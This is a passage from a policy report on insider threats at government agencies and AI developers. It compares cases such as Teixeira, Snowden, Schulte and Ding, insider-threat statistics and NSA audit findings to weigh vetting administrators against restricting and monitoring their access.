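Teixeira's methods were simpler. He worked in information technology for the 102nd Intelligence Wing at Otis Air National Guard Base on Cape Cod. Anyone who maintains a top-secret network needs a top-secret clearance, because they are bound to see some of the material on it. His job came with that clearance and an account on such a network, but it gave him no reason to read reports about the war in Ukraine.

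The wing blurred this line by encouraging its technicians to attend intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. The Air Force's inspector general later criticised the practice. The briefings gave the technicians more secret information than they needed and made colleagues less sure when to challenge someone for reading intelligence.

Teixeira had held a Top Secret clearance since 2021, even though his high school had suspended him in 2018 after a classmate reported hearing him talk about guns and petrol bombs and make racial threats. The local police had cited the incident when they refused him a firearms permit. Adjudicators can fairly give less weight to something a person said at sixteen, but the inspector general found that nobody had told Teixeira's unit about the concerns raised when officials considered his clearance. If his supervisors had known,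 they might have reacted faster to what they saw later.

Internal memos that prosecutors filed in court describe three occasions when others noticed what Teixeira was doing with classified intelligence, yet he kept his access throughout. In September 2022 someone saw him taking notes on it and putting them in his pocket, and his superiors told him to stop taking notes. In October he asked very specific questions at an intelligence briefing, and they told him to stop his "deep dives" into such material. At the end of January 2023 a colleague saw him reading intelligence unrelated to his duties.

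The Air Force inspector general found that members of Teixeira's unit knew he was seeking out intelligence and failed to take proper action (Stars and Stripes, 2023). Investigators found no evidence that anyone in his chain of supervisors knew he was leaking it. Some members of the unit had seen most of the warning signs and deliberately reported only part of what they knew, in some cases because they thought security officials would overreact.

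The inspector general thought an earlier report would probably have ended the disclosures several months sooner, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*. A colleague didn't need to suspect a leak, only to report that a technician who had been told to stop reading intelligence was still doing it. Security staff could then have restricted his access while they looked into it.

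### What Teixeira took and what happened afterwards

Teixeira opened and printed hundreds of classified documents and posted images of them online, a prosecutor told the court (ABC7, *Pentagon secrets leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in prison*). He shared them with a small group on Discord, a messaging service popular with video-game players. They then spread to other sites and eventually reached pro-Russian military bloggers (GBH, *Pentagon secrets leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in prison*, 2024).

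Teixeira's disclosures went on for about a year, and officials traced him only after the documents had begun to circulate publicly. They did so partly through Discord's records and partly through the government's own logs of who had opened which documents. Those logs helped identify him within days, but nobody had used them earlier to ask why a network technician was reading so much about Ukraine.

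The FBI arrested Teixeira in April 2023, when he was 21. He pleaded guilty in March 2024 to six counts of wilfully retaining and transmitting national defence information. The Justice Department's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison* reports a sentence of 15 years in prison followed by three years of supervised release, with a ban on contact with foreign agents. Prosecutors had asked for nearly 17 years. Under the plea deal, they agreed not to bring further Espionage Act charges, and he had to answer questions from the Defense and Justice Departments about what he had done. He also agreed to resolve separate military charges of obstructing justice and disobeying a lawful order.

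The judge told Teixeira at his sentencing that it was "truly unfortunate" that others had not done more to stop him, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in US prison*. MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023) reports that those disciplined for dereliction of duty ranged from sergeants to colonels. The Air Force also removed the commander of the wing and reassigned the intelligence mission of Teixeira's group to other organisations. Eight months after his arrest, the group still did not have its mission back.

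The Pentagon planned tighter controls on classified information across the department, according to PBS News in *Pentagon secrets leaker Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in prison* (2024). Such controls limit what a cleared person can reach and carry away, so they can work even when clearing that person was a mistake.

### How much depended on administrator rights

Snowden used his position as an administrator. It let him search other people's personal drives, which ordinary users could not do, and the download programs were there for administrators like him. Because his job involved moving files in bulk, his copying did not set off the automatic alerts or seem unusual to the colleague who noticed his drive. This last advantage may have been the most valuable, and it did not depend on computer permissions. An AI developer's on-call engineer has much the same advantage.

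Much of Snowden's collection is harder to attribute to one kind of access. His download programs gathered internal web pages from the NSA and other agencies, and many other people with the right clearance could presumably read those pages too. His administrator rights don't explain the documents he gained access to as an analyst. Nobody has published a breakdown of the 1.5 million documents by the kind of access he used, so any claim that he took most of them using administrator rights is a guess.

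Snowden's move to Booz Allen complicates the case for vetting administrators first. An employer that reserved its closest scrutiny for people with privileged access might have scrutinized him less after the move, just as he became able to see more. The reported requests for colleagues' logins, if they happened, also show that his own access rights were limited.

Teixeira's title was technical, but nothing in the public record suggests he overrode any permissions. He read documents his account could open, printed them and took them home. The inspector general found that his unit had no controls over print jobs and that technicians on night shifts could spend hours alone. His job mattered because it gave him the account, but an intelligence analyst, a linguist or a clerk with the same account could have done much the same thing.

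The closest equivalent to Teixeira at an AI developer might be someone in IT who can read the researchers' internal documents because nobody has yet restricted them. Removing that unneeded access would be cheaper than a government investigation, and it would work on everyone in the same position, including people who would easily pass the investigation. Snowden is closer to a cluster engineer with root access, who may need broad powers to do the job. An employer has fewer options for such people, so the case for vetting them is stronger.

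### More vetting, better follow-up or less access

These two cases don't show that vetting is useless. The government cleared a great many other people who did not take secrets, and some of those it refused might have. A later section covers the general evidence. The cases can show what went wrong in vetting these two men, and in neither was the main problem a shallow investigation before the first clearance.

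In 2005 Snowden had not yet worked for the CIA. By 2011 he had worked there and fallen out with it, and a competent reinvestigation would have found the record. The most persuasive detail is that the CIA looked at his file and refused to take him back, while another agency, which had checked him too early, kept him on its networks. Better information sharing might well have stopped him from working in Hawaii. In Teixeira's case, officials had the relevant facts before they cleared him but did not pass them on to the people who worked with him.

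AI developers would find this hard to copy. An engineer who changes companies brings references, but the companies have no shared database like Scattered Castles, and former employers are often reluctant to say much for fear of being sued. Government vetting could help by giving investigators a reason to talk to old supervisors and a place to record what they learn, but only if investigators did so, which they did not in 2011.

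Continuous vetting would probably have added less, because it mainly covers life outside work, and the clearest warning signs in both cases appeared at work. Snowden had a history of defying managers and an unusually full network drive, and Teixeira kept taking notes and asking questions after being warned twice. Only colleagues, supervisors or user activity monitoring could have caught most of this. Teixeira's case is more damning because his unit noticed the signs and did too little, whereas Snowden's colleagues had seen much less.

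The argument for limiting access is stronger still. The House Intelligence Committee concluded that a few fairly simple changes would have stopped Snowden or greatly reduced what he could take. The NSA could have set its systems to detect the misuse of download programs, disabled removable storage for people who did not need it, and required a second person for every transfer to such storage. The committee already knew Snowden's methods, so measures aimed at them naturally look effective. Someone as patient as Snowden would have looked for another way to get the files out. Still, requiring a second person for copying would have been a serious obstacle however he reached the files, and it would not have depended on anyone guessing his state of mind.

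The NSA was slow to act on these lessons. The Department of Defense Inspector General found in 2016 that the agency had still not effectively reduced its number of privileged users. A developer that relied on technical controls alone would be taking a similar risk, because controls can take years to cover everyone after they are adopted, so vetting is a reasonable precaution in the meantime. But these two cases suggest that an employer with a limited budget should cut unneeded access and make sure supervisors report what they see before paying for deeper background checks.

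This ranking might change if the main fear is a foreign intelligence service, because neither man is known to have worked for one before taking the documents. Shortly after Snowden revealed himself, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress it was unclear whether there was a foreign connection. The House Intelligence Committee later stated that Snowden had been in contact with Russian intelligence services since arriving in Moscow, but he arrived there after the theft. Teixeira shared his documents with online friends, and the pro-Russian bloggers who later obtained them had not recruited him.

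Vetting could work better against a recruited spy than it did against Snowden and Teixeira, because a spy might leave traces that government investigators are trained to look for, such as unexplained money or undeclared foreign contacts. But both men were discovered because the secrets they took appeared in public, and an administrator who copied a model's weights for a foreign government would try to prevent that.

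## Other insider cases, and which jobs the offenders held

Some administrators have stolen secrets for foreign governments, unlike Snowden and Teixeira, who acted on their own. Abraham Lemma, an information technology contractor with a Top Secret clearance, worked at the State and Justice Departments and at the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites. In November 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to pass national defence information to Ethiopia. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia* (2026), he used his administrator access to take classified material out of a secure facility, and sent senior Ethiopian officials dozens of documents, notes and photographs. Much of the material concerned an armed conflict in Ethiopia. He has agreed to a prison term of between 10 and almost 22 years.

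Lemma's case suggests that vetting does not work much better against spies than it did against Snowden. He kept his clearance through more than two years of dealings with a foreign government, even though foreign contacts are one of the main things clearance investigators ask about.

The individual cases below differ in motive and employer. They show what administrators have done with their access, but only counted samples can show whether administrators do such things more often than other people.

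### Twitter's site-reliability engineer

Ali Alzabarah's case is probably the closest match to an AI developer's situation, because he worked for a private technology company and no government had vetted him. Twitter hired Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen, as a site-reliability engineer in 2013. His job of keeping the service running gave him no reason to read users' private details, but his access let him do so.

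In May 2015 Alzabarah flew to Washington and met a Saudi official. According to the FBI's criminal complaint, he began looking up users within about a week of returning, and over the next six months he opened the records of more than 6,000 accounts. Some belonged to critics of the Saudi government. The records could reveal a user's email address, phone number and approximate location. Twitter confronted him in December 2015 and put him on leave, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. US prosecutors charged him in 2019, when they could no longer arrest him.

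The same complaint accused a second Twitter employee, Ahmad Abouammo, who managed the company's partnerships with media figures in the Middle East. A jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, among other charges. Prosecutors linked him to searches of only a handful of accounts, while the engineer, who dealt with the same foreign official, searched far more. One pair of employees proves little, but few cases show the value of infrastructure access so directly.

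### A specialist in insider threats

Court documents describe Nathan Laatsch as most recently a data scientist and IT specialist for information security in the Insider Threat Division of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), according to Good Morning America. He joined the agency in 2019 but may have moved to the division later. The security company Bastille (2025) quotes an FBI affidavit that lists among his duties "enabling user activity monitoring" on people with access to DIA systems, including people under investigation.

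Laatsch held a Top Secret clearance. In an early 2025 email to a friendly foreign government, he objected to the Trump administration and offered to share classified information. ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with clearances, cites a Washington Post report that the country was Germany. The FBI received a tip about the email in March, and an agent then posed as a foreign official. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Employee Arrested for Attempting to Provide Classified Information* describes how Laatsch left a thumb drive in a park on 1 May. He later asked for citizenship in return for more documents.

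He told the agent that colleagues would struggle to open a case on him secretly, because they would have to change his permissions and he would notice. He also thought he could avoid the "stupid mistakes" that got other people caught. His remarks are good support for the claim that security staff know what monitoring is in place, since he was one of them and said this while committing the crime.

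He copied documents by hand onto notepaper, which took 40 to 60 minutes each, and carried the pages out in his socks or lunch box. Anyone who could read the documents could have done the same. His job probably taught him to avoid copying files electronically at work, where monitoring software might record it, but DIA's cameras filmed him writing and hiding the notes.

According to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*, he pleaded guilty in August 2026 and faces up to life in prison at his sentencing, due on 27 January 2027. He said he acted out of anger at an administration that took office more than five years after DIA hired him, so no investigation at the time of hiring could have found this motive. The case began with a tip, and a less friendly government might have kept quiet and accepted his offer.

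### A CIA developer with administrator rights

Joshua Schulte was a software developer who wrote hacking tools for the CIA from 2012 to 2016. He was also one of the developers with administrator rights over the network where the agency built and stored those tools, so an employer that identified administrators by job title would have missed him. Like other CIA staff doing such work, he had a Top Secret clearance.

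Schulte fell out with a colleague, and in March 2016 managers moved him to another branch. He then used his administrator rights to regain control of a project they had taken away from him. The managers noticed, warned him and decided to transfer the developers' administrator rights to another division. But according to prosecutors, Schulte had already opened an administrator session on one of the servers, and nobody closed it. On the evening of 20 April, after colleagues had gone home, he used that session to restore his rights and copy the backups of the whole archive of tools. He then returned the system to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files.

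WikiLeaks began publishing the material in March 2017 as "Vault 7". A jury deadlocked on the main charges against Schulte in 2020, a second jury convicted him in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison in February 2024. The sentence also covered a separate conviction for possessing images of child sexual abuse.

This case included almost everything that people fear an administrator could do: he granted himself access, used backups that few people look at, and erased records. The CIA took the obvious precaution of removing his rights, and failed only because it did not remove all of them. An internal CIA task force later found that staff shared administrator passwords and that the agency had no effective controls on removable storage. It also concluded that if the thief had given the tools to a hostile state instead of publishing them, the agency might still not have known they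 were gone.

### An engineer who held his employer to ransom

Daniel Rhyne was a "core infrastructure engineer" at an industrial company in New Jersey and its expert on virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on real ones. The FBI's complaint, published by the U.S. Department of Justice as *United States of America v. Daniel Rhyne* (2024), describes what he did in November 2023 to get money.

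Rhyne created a hidden virtual machine on the company's network, and someone using his laptop opened a company spreadsheet of passwords, including one for an account with administrator rights over the whole network. Through the hidden machine, he used that account to schedule commands that would delete 13 other administrator accounts, change the passwords of 301 users, and change the administrator passwords on 254 servers and 3,284 workstations. Less than an hour after the first commands ran, employees received an email claiming that the company's backups were gone. It threatened to shut down 40 servers a day unless the company paid 20 bitcoin, then worth about $750,000.

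He was much better at sabotage than at concealing it. He had searched the web for how to clear Windows logs, but investigators still traced the hidden machine to his laptop and his home internet connection. Camera footage and entry records showed him walking into the office minutes before his account logged in. He also used the same password for the hidden machine, the email account and the users he locked out.

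Rhyne pleaded guilty in April 2026 to extortion and intentional damage, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey's *Former Employee of National Industrial Company Pleads Guilty to Crimes*. He was sentenced to 32 months in prison, according to Townsend (2026), *Insider Cyber Extortion Plot Against Industrial Firm Lands Engineer in Prison*. The complaint doesn't describe how the company had vetted him, but it does show that the company kept passwords to privileged accounts in a spreadsheet. Fixing that would have been cheaper than any background check.

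### Who commits sabotage

Rhyne is fairly typical of the people in the best-known count of insider sabotage, *Insider Threat Study* (2005). Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues at the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer-security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, examined 49 cases between 1996 and 2002, drawn from public reports and Secret Service investigations. In each case, an insider used a computer to try to harm an organisation or a person in it.

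By job title, 86 percent of these insider saboteurs were technical staff. System administrators were the largest group at 38 percent, followed by programmers at 21 percent, and engineers and IT specialists at 14 percent each.

Classifying the offenders by access instead of job title gives a different result. Keeney and colleagues found that 90 percent of the insiders had received administrator or other privileged access when they were hired. If "administrator" means anyone with privileged access, then administrators committed nearly all the sabotage in the sample. Schulte would also count as an administrator, although he was called a developer. A government that wanted to vet likely saboteurs would do better to ask AI developers for a list of privileged accounts than for a list of job titles.

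Revenge at least partly motivated 84 percent of the insiders. An event at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute with a manager, prompted 92 percent of them to act. Before they acted, most had behaved in ways that worried other people.

Vetting is poorly suited to this pattern because an investigator cannot foresee that someone they approve will be demoted the following year. When they attacked, 59 percent of the saboteurs had already left their employer, and fewer than half of the whole group had authorised access. Many got in through accounts the employer had forgotten to close, or through secret accounts they had created for the purpose. About 30 percent had been arrested at some time, which an ordinary criminal-record check might have shown. But arrests are common among American men, and rejecting every applicant with one would exclude many harmless engineers.

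The sample also contains little evidence about sabotage specific to AI, because these insiders mostly deleted files, locked people out or crashed systems. Quietly corrupting a model would require understanding its training, and a researcher might be better placed to do that than an administrator.

In one of the few public cases of sabotage at an AI company, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research team's models. It later sued the intern for about $1.1 million. ByteDance said that widely shared estimates of the damage were exaggerated and that its commercial models were unaffected. The intern worked on research, and no reliable account suggests that doing the damage required an administrator's job.

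### Who steals from companies

CERT's researchers found a different group of offenders when they studied theft. In *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (2011), Moore, Cappelli and colleagues analysed 48 cases in which the insider's main aim was to steal confidential or proprietary information. The cases came from a larger CERT collection based mostly on court records, press reports and some interviews.

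They describe two main patterns. In one, an employee who feels entitled to the work takes it to a new job. In the other, an ambitious leader recruits colleagues to help take enough material to start a rival business or supply a foreign one. The thieves tended to steal close to when they resigned, and few simply wanted to sell what they had to the highest bidder.

*The CERT Guide to Insider Threats* (2012), by Cappelli, Moore and Trzeciak, compares the offenders across CERT's whole collection of cases. The saboteurs were typically system administrators, programmers and other technical staff with privileged access. Those who stole intellectual property were typically scientists, engineers, programmers and salespeople, and they usually took things they already had permission to use.

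The claim that administrators dominate sabotage while engineers and scientists dominate theft is roughly right for companies. However, programmers appear among the offenders in both categories, and the claim leaves out salespeople, who matter because customer lists and prices are also worth stealing.

The split arises because people who steal for a new job or a rival business want material they can use, so the thieves tend to be people who understand it. An engineer who takes a design can go on developing it elsewhere, while an administrator might not know which files are worth taking. Model weights are an exception because a thief doesn't need to understand them, so stealing them for a foreign government may resemble Lemma's crime more than the thefts in CERT's sample. If the target is a training technique, CERT's findings are a better guide, and they suggest that researchers are the greater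 risk.

### American spies since 1947

Espionage samples include people who stole on behalf of others. The longest-running sample comes from the Defense Department's Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC). In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), Katherine Herbig studied 209 people using open sources such as court documents, press reports and books. Most had been convicted of espionage or a related offence, and the rest included people who had fled or died before trial.

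This sample doesn't show how many of the spies were administrators. Herbig sorts jobs into broad fields, such as communications and intelligence, scientific and professional work, and general technical work. A modern system administrator could fit more than one of these fields, and the job barely existed for much of the period.

Communications staff were an older equivalent, though. They ran the machines that carried other people's secrets and looked after the keys that protected them. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling cipher material to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s, which let the Soviets read a huge volume of naval messages that Walker had never seen. He recruited family members and a friend, and his ring survived until 1985. A cluster engineer who gave away encryption keys would be doing something very similar.

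Herbig's findings on motive are clearer. Money was the most common motive overall, but it became less important after the Cold War. Divided loyalties, meaning attachment to another country or cause, were more prominent among people who began spying after 1990. This motive fits Lemma reasonably well. Vetting can also uncover more here than in the sabotage cases, because investigators can look for debts and foreign ties, but they can't record a grievance before it arises.

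The offenders also include Peter Williams, a general manager at a US defence contractor, who admitted stealing cyber trade secrets and selling them to a supplier of the Russian government. The U.S. Department of Justice puts the company's loss at more than $35 million. A programme that vetted only administrators would not have covered him.

### The known cases at American AI companies

Leaving aside the recording device found at OpenAI, which a later section covers, the best-documented American AI cases involve engineers who built things.

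Linwei Ding was a software engineer at Google who worked on software to make graphics chips more efficient at machine learning, according to Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* (2026). He began taking confidential files in 2022, while an early-stage Chinese company was courting him. He took thousands of pages about the chips and software that let Google's data centres train large models. Prosecutors said he pasted information into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account.

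None of that required root access. Ding was not an administrator, but he could steal secrets about infrastructure because his work developing software for the chips gave him a good reason to read about them.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. That August, a federal judge threw out all seven espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

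On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, and he must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing against the remaining convictions, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports. Descriptions of Ding as a proven Chinese government spy are now out of date.

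The accusations against Xuechen Li concern xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which Li joined in February 2024 as one of about 20 initial engineers. According to the company's complaint, as reported by PPC Land, he worked on parts of all its technology and had corresponding access. Other accounts call him a researcher. The distinction may not mean much at a company that small, and someone with his access could have had more power over the systems than an administrator at a larger firm.

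xAI alleges that Li uploaded its source code to a personal account in July 2025, three days before resigning to join OpenAI. It says he admitted the theft in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, and admitted trying to cover his tracks (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025)). A court temporarily barred him from working at OpenAI, which withdrew its offer. The law firm Beck Reed Riden, in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, describes FBI searches of his home, car and hotel room, and a federal criminal investigation.

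xAI also sued OpenAI, and lost. In June 2026 a judge dismissed that case for good, ruling that asking a recruit about past work does not amount to encouraging theft (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026)). The ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct and did not clear Li, whom xAI had sued separately. xAI's allegations in the OpenAI case reached well beyond him. They included a second engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, who it said had copied code for running its models, and a senior finance executive who it said had taken plans for new data centres to OpenAI. OpenAI's answer was that Fraiture had deleted whatever he downloaded before he started work there.

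These cases closely match CERT's description of intellectual-property theft. The accused mostly took, or allegedly took, material they already used at work, around the time they were moving to another business. No public prosecution has involved an administrator stealing a frontier model's weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because there are very few cases of any kind, and a lawsuit between competitors is unlikely to expose someone who steals weights for a government.

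### Why a share of offenders is not a rate

All of these samples show what share of known offenders held a given job. To decide whom to vet, the government needs to know how likely a person in that job is to offend. Estimating that likelihood also requires the number of people who held the job and did nothing wrong, which few studies of insiders include.

The arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose administrators make up a share *s* of offenders and a share *w* of the workforce. Their rate of offending, relative to everyone else's, is:

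[*s* / (1 − *s*)] ÷ [*w* / (1 − *w*)]

In Keeney and colleagues' sample, 38 percent of the saboteurs held the title of system administrator. If system administrators made up 5 percent of the staff at the organisations concerned, they were about 12 times as likely as their colleagues to commit sabotage. If they made up 20 percent, they were about two and a half times as likely, and if they made up 38 percent, they were equally likely.

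For sabotage, the missing number probably doesn't change the conclusion that system administrators were almost certainly over-represented. They were well under 1 percent of American workers at the time, and few organisations outside the technology industry could have employed close to 38 percent of their staff in that job. But the sample contains only sabotage carried out with computers, which favours people with the skill and access to do it, so it doesn't show that administrators are angrier or less honest than other employees.

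The missing number is a bigger problem for theft, because it could reverse the apparent conclusion. Suppose administrators are one in fifty employees at AI companies and commit one in ten thefts. Researchers and other staff would commit most of the thefts, but each administrator would be more than five times as likely to steal as each of the others. Vetting costs money per person, so the theft rate among administrators would matter more than their share of all thefts.

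Nobody has published the figures needed to calculate this rate for AI developers. A developer could easily count its own root accounts, but a single company would have so few confirmed thefts, perhaps none, that any rate it calculated would be close to meaningless.

Differences in detection rates also distort the counts. A company might catch half of its dishonest researchers but only a tenth of its dishonest administrators. If its records then showed ten researchers and two administrators, twenty of each would have stolen something. These rates are invented, but records plausibly undercount administrators relative to researchers, because some administrators can alter logs or know what the company monitors.

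This problem affects destructive sabotage less. Rhyne's employer, for example, was almost certain to notice that its administrators were locked out. Theft is easier to miss because copying files leaves the originals in place. The counts are therefore least reliable for theft, where administrators appear to pose less of a risk.

The way investigators caught the administrators in this section gives some support to that worry. The CIA learned of Schulte's theft when WikiLeaks published the stolen material, and the FBI learned of Laatsch from a tip about his email to a foreign government. The employer's own monitoring did not reveal the theft first in either case. Publication also exposed Snowden and Teixeira.

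But outsiders and accidents expose other thieves too. Google learned the extent of Ding's activities after finding out that he had presented himself as the head of a company at an investor conference in Beijing. The published cases are consistent with administrators being harder to catch than researchers, but they cannot show how much harder, if at all. Measuring the difference would take a test in which an employer had trusted staff in both kinds of job attempt a theft under controlled conditions, and counted how many attempts its security team noticed.

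## Audits of the privileged-user reforms made after 2013

After Snowden's disclosures, the NSA tried to limit what its administrators could do alone and to watch them more closely. In 2016, auditors found that it had done only part of what it set out to do. When it started, it did not know how many privileged users it had. These findings bear on vetting because restricting administrators is the main alternative to investigating them. If an agency with the NSA's money and motive had brought its administrators under control quickly, AI developers might be able to do the same, and the government would have less reason to look into anyone's background.

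### The rules already in force

The US government began tightening security on its classified networks before Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of documents. President Barack Obama responded in October 2011 with Executive Order 13587, which required every agency with access to classified networks to run an insider-threat programme under a senior official. Manning was not an administrator, and the order covered everyone who used the networks.

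Minimum standards followed in November 2012, requiring agencies to monitor what people did on classified networks and combine the results with information from security, personnel and counterintelligence files. A large download at night means little by itself, but it means more if the person has just been reprimanded or has hidden a foreign contact. In 2014 the Committee on National Security Systems, which writes security rules for such networks, required monitoring tools to be able to record keystrokes, capture screens, collect the contents of emails and chats, and track files after someone renamed or moved them.

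The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, also wanted to know who their privileged users were. The NSA told the director's office how many it had in June 2013, shortly after the first Snowden stories, and later sorted its system administrators into three tiers, as the office required. The published version of the Department of Defense Inspector General's 2016 audit redacts the June number, which may not have been reliable, because the NSA could not show the auditors how it had arrived at it.

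### The plan to cut administrators by 90 percent

Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, announced a much more drastic remedy in August 2013. He told a cybersecurity conference that the agency was "reducing our system administrators by about 90 percent", though "not fast enough" (Nextgov, *NSA Will Replace Potential Snowdens With Computers*, 2013). People had been moving data and securing networks, and he thought machines would probably do both jobs better. The agency then had about 1,000 system administrators (The World, 2013), so the cut would have left roughly 100.

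The plan would have made vetting easier, since investigating 100 people thoroughly takes far less work than investigating 1,000. But the remaining administrators would have run the software that replaced their colleagues, and each could have done more damage than before. AI developers face a similar trade-off as they automate the running of their clusters.

No public audit confirms that the NSA made the 90 percent cut in its system administrators. FCW's *Watchdog*, a 2017 news report on the inspector general's audit, described the agency as having culled them. The audit supports only the weaker claim that the NSA counted its system administrators and removed privileged access from people who didn't need it. It also records a steady rise in "privileged users", a wider group that includes network administrators and others with special rights. The number of system administrators could have fallen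 while the wider group grew. But a 90 percent cut would have been the NSA's best defence, and the published parts of its reply to the auditors don't mention one.

### Secure the Net

The NSA's main response was a campaign called Secure the Net, which began in June 2013 and grew to 40 measures. Some tightened controls on computer systems or data, and the rest increased oversight of staff. The director wanted all of them finished by June 2015. That month the NSA told the House and Senate intelligence committees that it had completed 34.

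Congress instructed the Department of Defense Inspector General to check whether the NSA had finished the campaign and fixed the weaknesses that Snowden had exploited. From January to July 2016 the auditors examined seven privileged-access measures that they considered especially important to security. They visited the NSA's headquarters, its centre in Texas, its data centre in Utah and a research laboratory at North Carolina State University. They did not choose the sites at random, so their results are not a reliable estimate of how common the same problems were across the agency.

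The resulting report, DODIG-2016-129, was secret when the auditors finished it in August 2016. The government released a heavily redacted version in June 2017 after a freedom of information request from the New York Times.

| Measure | Verdict | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Design a new model for system administration | Effective | The model, finished in December 2014, set tiers of access according to people's tasks |
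| Count system administrators and remove unneeded rights | Effective | The NSA identified the people doing this work and sorted them into tiers |
| Two-person control over data centres and machine rooms | Partial | Auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites |
| Two-stage login for system administration | Partial | The NSA started with some high-risk administrators but did not cover them all |
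| Software to monitor privileged users | Not effective | Monitoring did not cover everything that privileged users did |
| Fewer privileged users | Not effective | The number rose |
| Fewer people authorised to move data on removable storage | Not effective | The number rose |

The two successes were a design and a headcount, neither of which threatened anyone's ability to do their job. The NSA had more trouble with measures that would have removed people's access or recorded how they used it.

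### The missing count

To reduce its number of privileged users, the NSA needed to know how many it had. Officials told the auditors that they had worked out the original number from a manually kept spreadsheet, which they no longer had.

In the summer of 2013, the NSA removed privileged access from a group of users. Its deputy chief information officer said that the agency chose them arbitrarily. To regain access, they had to email an explanation of why they needed it. The deputy chief information officer said that the NSA considered each justification before restoring access, and several users confirmed to the auditors that they had gone through this process. However, the NSA didn't remove access from its remaining privileged users and make them justify getting it back.

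The NSA recorded its reduction in privileged users as complete in July 2013, but people were still applying in September to get their access back. The number of privileged users rose consistently once these applications began, and the auditors tracked the increase until May 2016. They repeatedly asked the NSA for figures from before and after it removed users' access, but the agency could not supply them. In the inspector general's view, the exercise had given the agency a baseline from which it could have started making cuts, but the agency reported the baseline itself as a cut.

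Much the same thing happened with "data transfer agents", whom the NSA authorises to copy files to or from its systems on removable storage. Snowden used removable storage to take files out of the network, so a short and accurate list of these agents should have been a priority. The old list, also kept by hand, had become corrupted in the months before his disclosures. In January 2014 the NSA told everyone who wanted this authority to apply afresh. By March it had declared the measure complete, after finding that the number of applications was lower than an old estimate that its own officials called unsubstantiated. The number of approved agents grew for the next 12 months.

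The NSA's deputy chief information officer told the auditors that the agency had designed the exercise only to identify and vet agents, not to reduce their number. However, the NSA's own name for the measure referred to reducing the number of authorised agents.

Motherboard, a technology news site, raised the possibility that a foreign adversary had sabotaged the lists to hide who could remove secrets. It offered no evidence, and lists maintained by hand often go wrong without sabotage. Its other suggestion, that the NSA was hiding how many people it had given these rights, is more plausible but also unproven.

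Ordinary habits could also explain the rise. An engineer who needs extra rights to finish a task has a good reason to ask for them, and a manager who refuses will delay the work, but nobody has an equally pressing reason to give rights back. The NSA's workload was also growing, so some of the new privileged users may have needed their rights. Its chief information officer, Gregory Smithberger, told the auditors that the intelligence agencies were moving to a shared computing environment and that the NSA was doing most of the technical work.

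These findings are a problem for a policy of vetting administrators first, because the government would need a list of them. A modern AI developer should find the list easier to make than the NSA did, since its identity system can report which accounts hold privileged rights. But that report could miss people, such as someone who knows a shared administrator password or a developer who, like Schulte, has an old session open on a server. It would also go out of date quickly, because a manager can grant root access in an afternoon, while a background investigation takes much longer. A vetting programme would therefore require the developer to wait until people had been vetted before giving them privileged access, which is a stricter rule than supplying the government with names.

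### Unlocked racks, logins and monitoring

The NSA's two-person rule was meant to stop anyone from working alone in the rooms that housed its servers. The auditors found that staff followed consistent procedures for deciding who could enter. But they saw unlocked server racks and other unsecured equipment inside the rooms in Texas, Utah and North Carolina. The agency had no guidance on who should hold the rack keys or how to track them.

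A locked rack limits even people authorized to be in the room to the machines they came to work on. If the racks are open, the agency has to rely on the second person to notice a colleague going to the wrong one. This is a weakness in the two-person rule, which the House Intelligence Committee thought might have stopped Snowden, although the committee meant a second person for copying files and the auditors were checking rooms.

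Two-stage login, which requires an administrator to prove their identity in at least two separate ways, protects mainly against people who use someone else's password, as Snowden allegedly did. It would also hinder outside intruders. The NSA began with the administrators it considered highest risk. Officials admitted that they had followed no formal process for deciding which administrators in one tier to include first, and some high-risk administrators still lacked two-stage login in 2016.

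The failure on monitoring is probably the most serious. The Department of Defense Inspector General concluded that the NSA had not fully introduced technology to oversee what its privileged users did, and recommended automated monitoring of all system and network administrators. The 2012 standards already required agencies to monitor activity on classified networks, yet more than three years later some of the people best able to misuse those networks were still not fully monitored. The government has blacked out nearly all the details, so readers of the public version cannot tell how much those people could do unobserved.

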